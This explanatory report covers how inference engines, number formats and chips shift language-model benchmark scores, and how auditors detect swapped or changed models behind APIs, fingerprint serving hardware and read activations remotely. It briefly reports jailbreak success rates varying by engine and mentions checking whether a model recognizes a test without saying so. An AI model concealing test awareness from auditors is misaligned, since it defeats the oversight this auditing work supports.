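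For GLM-5.2, CAISI tested a smaller 8-bit version instead of the original 16-bit weights because Z.ai, the developer, appeared to use the 8-bit version for its own customers. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, partly to make sure that the smaller format had not made the model noticeably worse. This is better practice than a single check, but both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they don't check the model's performance on the long agent tasks.

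CAISI also said it had not used Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and warned that tests on those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. One reason is that a company's filters don't come with the weights, so an auditor who found a difference would need to rule out the filters before attributing it to the chips.

According to the same appendix, CAISI ran the math benchmarks with a short prompt from Z.ai that specifies how the model should lay out its answer and state its confidence. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. On a large test, that is a bigger change than Yuan and colleagues got from varying the GPU setup.

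## The same model scored on different inference engines

CAISI did not name its inference engine in any of those three reports. The engine can change a model's score even when the weights, questions and chip stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found gaps of up to 16.6 percentage points between engines. The largest gaps came mostly from hidden settings that a user can correct. Moving to a different Nvidia GPU changed scores by at most one point.

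### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues compared the inference engines vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models in PyTorch. They ran five open-weight models, each with 4 to 30 billion weights, on a single Nvidia H100. The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math problems), GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

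The researchers tried to make the engine the only difference between tests. They gave every engine the weights in the same 16-bit format, FP16, and applied the chat template themselves so that no engine would use its own. They used greedy decoding and sent one prompt at a time, which removes the effect of batch size. They repeated each test with 12 random seeds, and most setups gave the same score every time.

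The table shows the gap, in points, between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each model.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

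The median gap is about 3.3 points. The 16.6-point gap comes from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the transformers library and 61.87% with Ollama.

These gaps rarely changed how the models ranked. Pape and colleagues compared each engine's ranking of the five models on each benchmark with the ranking from transformers, and 19 of the 20 matched, partly because the models' scores were far apart. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond, where the DeepSeek model moved ahead of Qwen3 4B by one question.

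Average scores also understate how many answers changed. Ollama and transformers gave different final answers to 27% of the GSM8K problems with the DeepSeek model, or about 361 problems, but the score fell by the equivalent of only 219 problems. Some of the other changes must have turned wrong answers into right ones or into different wrong ones.

Safety results also varied. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on the DeepSeek model differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. With vLLM, 51.8% of the attacks worked. If the researchers used the benchmark's standard 100 requests, the gap is about nine requests. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all of the attacks on every engine. Pape and colleagues did not repeat this test with the hidden settings corrected, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

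### Hidden settings and numerical drift

One hidden setting is whether the engine adds a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Ollama adds it even when the user instructs it to leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy added it for the DeepSeek model. Removing the token raised GSM8K scores by 8.3 points for Llama on Ollama, 7.4 for DeepSeek on Ollama and 4.7 for DeepSeek on LMDeploy.

Ollama also applies a "repetition penalty", which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A worked math solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty probably pushes the model toward wrong ones. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.7 points. The researchers corrected each setting separately, and the two gains on Ollama add up to 19 points. That is more than the whole gap, so the gains must overlap.

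Without these settings, the engines produce nearly the same GSM8K scores. The DeepSeek model scored between 78.24% and 78.47% on the four engines that did not add the token to its prompts, and 78.24% on LMDeploy once the researchers had removed the token.

The remaining variation is numerical drift, which comes from differences in rounding. Qwen3 4B shows it most clearly because its template doesn't use the extra token and the penalty didn't change its scores. Its results still varied by 4.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about eight questions.

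Part of the drift comes from features that make engines fast. With prefix caching, an engine saves its work on the opening of one prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. This splits the computation differently, which changes the order of additions. Turning prefix caching off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points on Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 points on llama.cpp. Engines also handle exact ties between tokens differently. PyTorch always picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search happens to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points and did not change Llama's.

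An auditor needs to respond differently to the two causes. A wrong setting can push the score in the same direction on question after question, and a longer test won't correct that error. Drift raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others, so much of its effect cancels out over a large test.

The study may understate the drift most auditors would see, because bfloat16, the usual format, keeps fewer digits than FP16. Yuan and colleagues compared the two formats using a very similar set of models. When they varied the GPUs and batch size for the same DeepSeek model, its answers to 500 math problems first differed after an average of 65 tokens in bfloat16, 395 in FP16, and 1,826 in the 32-bit format, FP32.

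### From one token to a different answer

Rounding can change a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions in models' answers and found that at about 1% of them, the top token was no more than about 10% more likely than the runner-up (for example, 42% against 38%). Moving between GPUs in bfloat16 typically changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%.

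These figures give a rough chance of a switch. About 0.6% of positions are close enough for a 6% change to matter, and half of the changes go in the direction that widens the gap instead of closing it. That leaves a chance p of about 0.3% per token. The chance of at least one switch in an answer of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

which comes to about 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000. In FP32 the rounding differences are thousands of times smaller, and the chance for 1,000 tokens falls below 0.1%. This explains why reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, seldom give the same text on two machines. Cooper and colleagues' fuller version of this calculation predicted rates that were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of what they measured.

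Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 prompts to an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again alongside other requests. Most pairs of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token they usually had almost no further run of matching tokens. This comparison is strict, since one added word puts every later token out of line even if the two answers make the same points.

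Rounding affects some models more than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that it noticeably changes a token's probability when that probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. A model that is nearly certain of most tokens will therefore give steadier answers. They suggest that an auditor could estimate the effect of rounding from the token probabilities in a single run, which would take much less computation than repeating the whole test.

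### How much is due to the chip?

Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test for two models on an Nvidia L40, a GPU with a different design from the H100. Their results allow a direct comparison between the effects of changing the inference engine and changing the GPU.

| Engine | Llama, H100 | Llama, L40 | DeepSeek, H100 | DeepSeek, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23% | 83.93% | 78.47% | 78.01% |
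| llama.cpp | 84.15% | 84.00% | 78.24% | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 84.53% | 84.76% | 73.54% | 73.31% |
| Ollama | 74.30% | 73.31% | 61.87% | 61.71% |
| SGLang | 84.23% | 83.62% | 78.24% | 78.92% |
| vLLM | 83.85% | 84.08% | 78.32% | 78.54% |

Changing the GPU but not the engine moved the score by at most 0.99 points, with a median of 0.23. Ollama stayed about 10 points behind for Llama and 16 for DeepSeek on both GPUs. On this test, switching between engines without hidden settings changed the score about as much as switching GPUs did.

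Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that the number format matters more than the type of GPU. They measured how much the probability of the DeepSeek model's top token varied as they changed the number of GPUs and the batch size. On competition math in bfloat16, the standard deviation was 0.42 percentage points on A100s and 0.38 on L40S GPUs. In FP16, it was 0.07 and 0.06.

All of those chips are Nvidia's. Fu and colleagues tested Huawei's Ascend 910 alongside three Nvidia GPUs and found that the size of the random variation was similar on all four. This suggests that the Ascend is about as stable as the Nvidia chips. But they compared repeated runs on each chip, not one chip's answers with another's, so the result doesn't show whether different chips give the same answers.

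Switching to another company's chip usually also means using a different version of the inference engine, possibly with different default settings. If a model scores lower after the switch, either the chip or the engine could be the cause, and an auditor who can't get both chips will have trouble telling which.

Scores vary much more when auditors rent access to a model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of popular open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies' online services. Ríos and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored between roughly 0% and about 85%, depending on the provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of 15 providers, on which Together and Fireworks scored around 80% and Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

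For the large gaps, Epoch AI's account doesn't support the claim by Ríos and colleagues that "much of this variation is rooted in the hardware itself". Epoch AI lists services that rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or cut-off answers, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised or took longer than ten minutes. It retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so a service that kept rejecting half the questions couldn't score above 50%. Random guessing gets about 25% on GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions, so a score near zero means most answers were missing or unreadable.

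Fireworks scored around 80% when Epoch AI called its service directly, but requests sent through OpenRouter, which passes them on to many providers, ran into rate limits and cut-off answers. The chips were presumably the same both times. Epoch AI mentions hardware as one of several possible influences and calls the effect of splitting a model over GPUs in different ways "measurable, but small".

A chip-specific bug could still ruin a score, as Nvidia's faulty kernel for DeepSeek V4 did. Engineers can fix such a bug, unlike the rounding differences that Ríos and colleagues describe, which are unavoidable.

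### Do models do worse on chips they were not trained on?

Ríos and colleagues also say that performance degrades when a model trained on one platform is served on another, but the paper they cite, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is about something else. If the claim were true in general, auditors would need the developer's chips to measure a model fairly.

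Qi and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. To save time, developers generate the answers with a fast inference engine and update the weights with separate training software. The engine and the training software round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In bfloat16, these differences can grow until training collapses. In one test, accuracy under standard training peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training software, and then fell. With FP16 in both the engine and the training software, training was stable and accuracy reached about 99%.

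In the main experiments, both programs ran on Nvidia A100 chips. The researchers never trained a model on one company's chips and served it on another's. When they ran a finished model in three number formats, its AIME 2024 scores were close: 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

Qi and colleagues argue that training adjusts the weights to suit the training software's rounding, so they may not be the best weights for the inference engine. The best bfloat16 method reached 34% on AIME 2024, against 39% for FP16, and the researchers attribute part of that difference to this effect. But the FP16 model had also trained better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. By the same logic, the weights might not be the best for a different chip, but this is untested, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a model trained on a TPU or Ascend chip will do worse on an Nvidia GPU.

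### What it costs to get the same answer twice

The easiest remedy is to report the whole stack. Pape and colleagues recommend naming the engine and its version, the exact weights and number format, the chip, the decoding settings, the chat template and any features used to speed up inference. An auditor can also publish a container, which packages the software so that it is ready to run. Researchers often leave these details out. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 2,257 that ran an open model without releasing code. Only 36% of those named the engine.

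Auditors could all use the transformers library as a common standard, but it produced only 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, while SGLang produced 137. A sensible compromise is to run the full test on a fast engine and rerun a few hundred of the questions on transformers as a check.

Repeating a test reduces random variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at random on AIME 2024, the DeepSeek model's average score had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. The extra runs take four times as much computing, and they can't reveal a hidden setting. On Ollama, the DeepSeek model got the same low GSM8K score with all 12 seeds.

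Higher precision makes switches rare instead of averaging them out. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to 32 bits before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. When Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three types of GPU, the text differed on at most 0.51% of problems. Cooper's method, which fixes the order of additions on every GPU, was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

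Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second with batch-invariant kernels, the fixed-order kernels that Thinking Machines Lab used. The slowdown also affects everyone sharing the machine. With 11 requests running, output dropped from 931 tokens per second to 415 because one of them required a repeatable answer.

LLM-42, the method that Gond and colleagues propose, avoids most of that cost by checking the tokens after generating them:

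1. The engine generates a block of tokens, such as 64, with its normal fast kernels.
2. It processes the block again in a single pass that always has the same size. A kernel normally adds in the same order for inputs of the same size, so this second pass gives the same result every time.
3. If the tokens match, the engine keeps them. If one differs, it keeps those before it, takes the second pass's choice for that token and discards the rest.
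4. It replaces its stored working data with the data from the second pass and continues from there.

The check is fast because the model can process a whole block at once, whereas it has to generate tokens one at a time. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than normal. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in all but one of the tests, and it had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. Gond and colleagues tested it on only one model, which has 8 billion weights.

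LLM-42 and batch-invariant kernels would both help an auditor who wants to replay an answer on the same type of GPU. Neither makes two types of GPU produce the same answer, because the fixed order of operations can differ between them. They also don't correct wrong settings, so an engine with the wrong repetition penalty would give the same wrong answer every time.

### When two audits disagree

Suppose two auditors test the same model on the same n questions and get different scores. The useful numbers are b, the questions that only the first auditor's copy got right, and c, those that only the second's did. The scores differ by (b − c)/n. If the two setups are equally good, chance will only rarely make b and c differ by more than about

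2 × √(b + c)

Suppose 20 of the 198 results on GPQA-Diamond changed between engines. The limit is then a net difference of about nine questions. If 14 results changed in one direction and 6 in the other, the four-point difference in score could easily be chance, but a split of 15 to 5, a five-point difference, probably isn't. Auditors can do this calculation only if the results for each question are published, as Pape and colleagues recommend.

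By this test, Ollama's low GSM8K score is clearly a real effect. At most 361 results changed, so chance would explain a difference of about 38 questions, but the actual difference was 219. The models' order changed only once. The DeepSeek model led Qwen3 4B by one question with LMDeploy and trailed it by five with transformers. Two different models would probably get different results on dozens of questions, so neither lead is much evidence of which is better.

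Passing the test shows that two setups differ, but it doesn't show that the model or the chip caused the difference. As a rough guide from the results above, a difference of less than one point on a thousand or more easy questions, or less than five points on about 200 hard ones, is normal for the same model on two sound setups. A contest with 30 problems is too small to compare setups unless the auditors repeat it many times. This guide is based on results from models with up to 30 billion weights running on Nvidia GPUs, and results for larger models or on other companies' chips may vary more.

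When the difference is bigger, the auditors should first count failed and cut-off answers, then compare the decoding settings and the exact tokens that reached the model. If those match, they can run the same questions on a reference engine. It makes sense to suspect the chip only after these checks.

Scores on agent tests need a wider margin of error. Epoch AI reports that switching the program that lets a model use tools changed SWE-Bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 on that test differed from the developer's by less than these amounts.

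For dangerous capabilities, the average score may matter less than whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all. If one auditor gets working instructions for a weapon and another doesn't, rounding alone could explain the difference, and the first result is still valid. The second auditor should ask many times and compare success rates, but small counts can still mislead, since the same model on the same machine could easily succeed six times in one set of 100 attempts and twice in another.

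## Closed models served on undisclosed hardware

A closed model's dependence on particular chips rarely prevents an auditor from testing it through an API, because the developer or a cloud partner runs the model. But the auditor usually doesn't know which chip and inference engine produced the replies, or whether customers' replies will come from the same ones, and this limits what the auditor can conclude from the test.

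### How often developers name their chips

Ríos and colleagues tried to measure how many developers disclose their training hardware. They used a program to search the pages of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026, along with any linked research papers and GitHub code, for terms associated with particular chips. A strong term, such as "cuda" for Nvidia or "libtpu" for Google, could be enough to identify the hardware. If the program found only weaker signs, a language model decided. This produced the earlier figures of 1,581 models with signs of Nvidia hardware and at least 40% with no sign of any chip.

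The word "cuda" is poor evidence that a developer trained a model on Nvidia chips. Model pages often include sample code for running the model, and in PyTorch that code may mention "cuda" whatever chips the developer used for training. PyTorch code for AMD's chips also contains the word, so the program could misclassify an AMD-trained model as an Nvidia one. Some of the other terms are also poor evidence. The program treats "inferentia" as a strong sign of Amazon training hardware, though Inferentia is Amazon's chip for running finished models. It treats "jax.distributed" as a sign of TPUs, though JAX also runs on GPUs.

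These mistakes make developers look more open than they are. Other mistakes make them look less open, because some Chinese developers name their chips only in Chinese-language announcements, and the program didn't track smaller chipmakers such as Cerebras. Both headline figures are therefore rough. Ríos and colleagues published their code and data, so someone could check a sample by hand.

The study also covers training, but an auditor mostly needs to know what hardware the model runs on now. Ríos and colleagues call the hardware used to run models "just as opaque" but give no count. For closed models, they cite Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38% of them. They expect an even smaller share of developers to disclose it directly, presumably because some database entries rely on other people's reports.

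### Several kinds of chip behind one model

Google trains its models on its own TPUs. Ríos and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic each have public links to three kinds of chip (Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium), but neither company discloses which chips trained which model.

Even a public statement about hardware can be ambiguous. OpenAI and Nvidia said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a large cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), a news digest, reports that the SemiAnalysis analyst Dylan Patel says the statement refers only to the later stages of training, and that OpenAI built the base model on Nvidia's previous generation of chips.

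In September 2025 Anthropic revealed more than usual about how it serves its models when it published an account of several faults that had made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that it runs Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, that each needs its own optimizations, and that it holds them to "strict equivalence standards". One of the faults was a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs. It affected approximate top-k, which picks out the highest-scoring tokens, and disrupted requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

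An auditor testing Haiku 3.5 during those two weeks could have received a mixture of sound and faulty answers with no way to separate them. If a fifth of the requests had gone to faulty machines that scored ten points lower, the overall score would have fallen by two points, which could be mistaken for chance variation on a test as short as GPQA-Diamond.

The mixture can depend on the test, too. Lockwood, who keeps a public list of Anthropic's disclosures about its systems, notes that the company sets aside separate pools of GPUs for long texts, so a check with short questions might run on different machines from a long agent task. The mixture also changes over time. In April 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring "significant new capacity online in the coming months".

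A developer's published results may come from yet another setup. OpenAI (2026) states in the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, that unless otherwise noted, the results come from evaluations "we ran in an offline setting". That wording leaves open whether the tests used the same chips and engine as the live service.

### Comparing samples of text

An auditor can look for differences without knowing anything about the hardware. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two sources of text are the same model:

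1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, cut off at 50 tokens.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs from the API (A), pairs from the trusted copy (B) and mixed pairs (M), and calculates A + B − 2M.
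4. The auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy, to find out how large a result chance alone produces.

If pairs from the same source match at six positions on average and mixed pairs match at five, the result is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. If the two sources are the same model, mixed pairs match about as often as same-source pairs, so the result is close to zero.

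With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models compressed to fewer bits or altered to add a hidden watermark to their text. It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit version from the 32-bit original. Since those two differ mainly in rounding, the test would probably also miss a switch between two chips that both work correctly, which suits an auditor who only wants to catch serious changes.

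Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (services that offer a particular model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models, and 11 endpoints failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. Groq, which designs its own unusual chips, passed for two models and failed for two. So an uncommon chip doesn't necessarily make an endpoint fail, but researchers can't tell from the test why an endpoint failed.

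The test is harder to use on a closed model because the auditor has no trusted copy. The auditor could instead compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, with those from the same model on a cloud partner's service, or with answers the developer supplies. A match would show that the two sources behave alike, but it would not prove that either is the version described in the system card.

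Small changes to a model are also hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. They also found that differences between inference software could cause false alarms.

Researchers have since proposed stronger tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each API answer with many answers from a local copy of the model. Its questions look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to spot an audit and send those requests to the real model.

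TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a problem with both earlier tests. Honest providers use different temperatures (the setting for randomness), repetition penalties and system prompts, all of which change the text. Once the researchers allowed for that variation, neither test could detect from 200 requests that a provider had replaced 10% of its answers with another model's.

Their own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It then adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch and counts the answers that are still very surprising. An honest provider's settings should shift all the answers together, while a substitute model should leave a few odd ones. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time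 for any of 26 apparently honest endpoints. In one test setting, it never caught an older model from the claimed model's family.

Both newer tests require the model's weights. An auditor can use them to check a company hosting an open-weight model, but only the developer or someone else with white-box access could run them on a closed model.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

Chauvin and colleagues offer a method better suited to closed models, because it needs neither weights nor token probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but the first token for a border input varies between the two. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

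To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later checks for changes by asking for three more answers to each. One input is not enough because, if two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

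The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed that the company had made one of these changes by redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year at the average price of the models monitored, although leading closed models cost more.

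The method detects a change but can't identify its cause, because a new GPU, compiler or CUDA version could break a tie just as new weights could. It also didn't work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, since the first token was part of the hidden text. The same problem would affect any closed model that hides its reasoning and doesn't let users turn reasoning off.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from the same group that can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output. But the method requires the API to return log-probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

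### Identifying the chip from the answers

Rounding differences can also help an auditor identify the chip in use. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write random words, a task in which many tokens have similar scores. They recorded the log-probabilities of the top 256 candidates for each token and split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction. They then trained a classifier to recognize the patterns each setup produced.

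In one experiment, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three Nvidia GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the attention software. It was right 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% for random guessing. It identified every bfloat16 setup correctly, but its accuracy for FP16 was only 64% to 74%. In another experiment, it distinguished an Amazon Inferentia chip, an AMD GPU and an Nvidia GPU, each in two number formats, with 96.4% accuracy. The researchers didn't test a TPU.

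The classifier had learned from the same model it was tested on, which an auditor of a closed model couldn't arrange without the developer's help. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on some language models and tested it on others, accuracy was between 22.7% and 60.3%, against 25% for guessing. That test was also easier, because the classifier only had to identify the number format and not the chip. The auditor also has to match the provider's batch size, which changes constantly on a busy service, and needs 256 log-probabilities per token, far more than any API that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned.

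Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, did not need log-probabilities. They used prompts that make small numerical differences visible in the output text, such as yes-or-no questions on which the model is almost undecided. They tested three small models on 30 combinations of inference engine, attention software and Nvidia GPU. The table shows their classifier's accuracy, averaged over the models.

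| Component | Random guess | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough. But at higher temperatures, the results depend on knowing the provider's setting. When the researchers trained the classifier at one temperature and tested it at another, its accuracy for GPUs fell to between 34% and 42%, barely better than guessing.

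Wimbauer and colleagues accept that the method is infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders cannot build the reference systems that the classifier learns from. A developer could solve this by running an auditor's prompts on each of its chip types and sharing the labeled answers, but it would be simpler to tell the auditor which chips it uses.

### What a developer could reasonably disclose

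Developers have some good reasons for not disclosing what they run. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which engine a service uses can target its known weaknesses, and that researchers recently found critical ones in both vLLM and SGLang. This is a strong argument against publishing the exact engine version, but a much weaker one against telling an auditor in confidence.

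Commercial secrecy is a less convincing reason for withholding the type of chip. In its account of the 2025 faults, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". Yet it had just named all three of its chip families, apparently without much harm, and companies already announce their big chip deals. The RUSI taskforce also gave a low rating to the risk that hardware requirements would help a rival copy a model. How a developer divides its traffic among suppliers is probably more sensitive, since it could reveal costs and weaken the company's position in negotiations.

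A line in a system card naming one chip might also soon be out of date, because developers move traffic between machines all the time. A label on each answer would avoid that problem. It could give the exact model version, the number format, the chip family and a code for the serving setup. The code would change whenever the developer changed the engine, compiler or settings, but wouldn't have to reveal what they were. The developer would keep the full record in case two audits disagreed. Cai and colleagues already ask providers for exact model versions and number formats.

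With these labels, an auditor could state which version they tested and on what chips, and find out from the developer whether customers get the same setup. The auditor could also check whether answers differ between chips. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the requests went to faulty machines, 2,000 labeled answers would include about 400 from those machines. A ten-point gap between those 400 answers and the other 1,600 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

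A developer could still mislabel its answers, by mistake or on purpose. Border inputs would provide an easy but partial check. If the answers to these inputs changed but the setup code didn't, the auditor would have a specific reason to ask for the developer's records.

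## Reading a model's internals with tools built for PyTorch

Comparing a model's answers can show that something has changed, but an auditor has to read the model's activations to check whether it recognizes a test without stating it in its output. Most public tools for reading activations need PyTorch, and they now work on open-weight models with a trillion parameters. Published accounts of outside access to closed models hardly mention activations, so there is little evidence about how much trouble the choice of framework would cause for auditors of those models.

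### Sending an experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service with funding from the National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a library that extends PyTorch, and send them to NDIF. Access is free, according to NDIF.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and found that researchers mostly studied weak ones. Since February 2023, about 61% of the papers had used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much stronger models were free to download by then, so secrecy can't fully explain this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to engineering and the cost of computing.

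In one of their examples, a researcher gives the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and changes three numbers inside one layer, which makes the model reverse its meaning and produce a word like "lie". It works like this:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, without the weights.
2. The researcher writes PyTorch code that picks out the layer by name and sets the three numbers to 10. NNsight doesn't run this code yet. It records the operations as an "intervention graph", which also notes where each value leaves the model and where the altered value goes back in.
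3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that hold the model.
4. NDIF runs the model on the prompt. At the chosen layer it makes the change, and the later layers carry on from the altered numbers.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case the model's scores for the next token.

The same method can compute gradients, alter a copy of the weights or run a small training loop. A graph can't send a value back to an earlier layer, because the model has already run that layer.

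Graphs also make it safer to share a model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal tool Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF can run several people's graphs on one copy without permanently changing it. A company that let in an outside auditor might also like graphs because its staff could check one before running it.

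### Why the code goes to the model

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, storing one list per layer takes

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes

or about 4.1 megabytes per token. A million tokens, which is only 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, would take 4.1 terabytes. Sending that much data at 60 megabytes per second, the speed of the network in one of the NDIF tests, would take about 19 hours. If the researcher's code runs beside the model and reduces each token to a single two-byte score, the result is two megabytes.

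Moving the model to the researcher is no easier. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so holding them in memory requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Many audits need far less data than this. One layer's activations for the last token of 10,000 prompts come to about 330 megabytes, which is easy to download. Changing activations remotely is harder, because the model can't continue until it receives the new values. Petals, a system in which volunteers share the work of running a model, sends the activations to the researcher's computer and waits for the altered ones. NDIF makes the change on the server and was much faster than Petals in a test of this kind.

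The volume of data is a burden even for people with their own machines. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it collected activations from one layer of the trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. To train a sparse autoencoder, it needed activations from 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into "features", patterns that often correspond to ideas people can name.

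At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified the SGLang engine and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,900 at $4 each. An academic group could pay that, but it might struggle to find someone who could modify SGLang.

### What fast software hides

The usual way to read an activation in PyTorch is with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module (a part of the model) runs. The hook receives the module's inputs or outputs and can replace them. In principle, hooks work on any chip that runs the model as ordinary PyTorch modules, but software that speeds up large models often interferes with hooks.

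For example, each attention head computes how strongly every token relates to every other. For a 10,000-token prompt, this produces a table of 100 million numbers per head, or 200 megabytes at 16 bits. Fast kernels such as FlashAttention compute the table in small blocks and never store all of it, so a hook cannot read it. vLLM (2026) describes the table as "hidden by design" in a post introducing glassbox, a plug-in that extracts signals from attention while the model runs. An auditor can often switch to a slower kernel that keeps the table, after checking that the model's answers stay the same.

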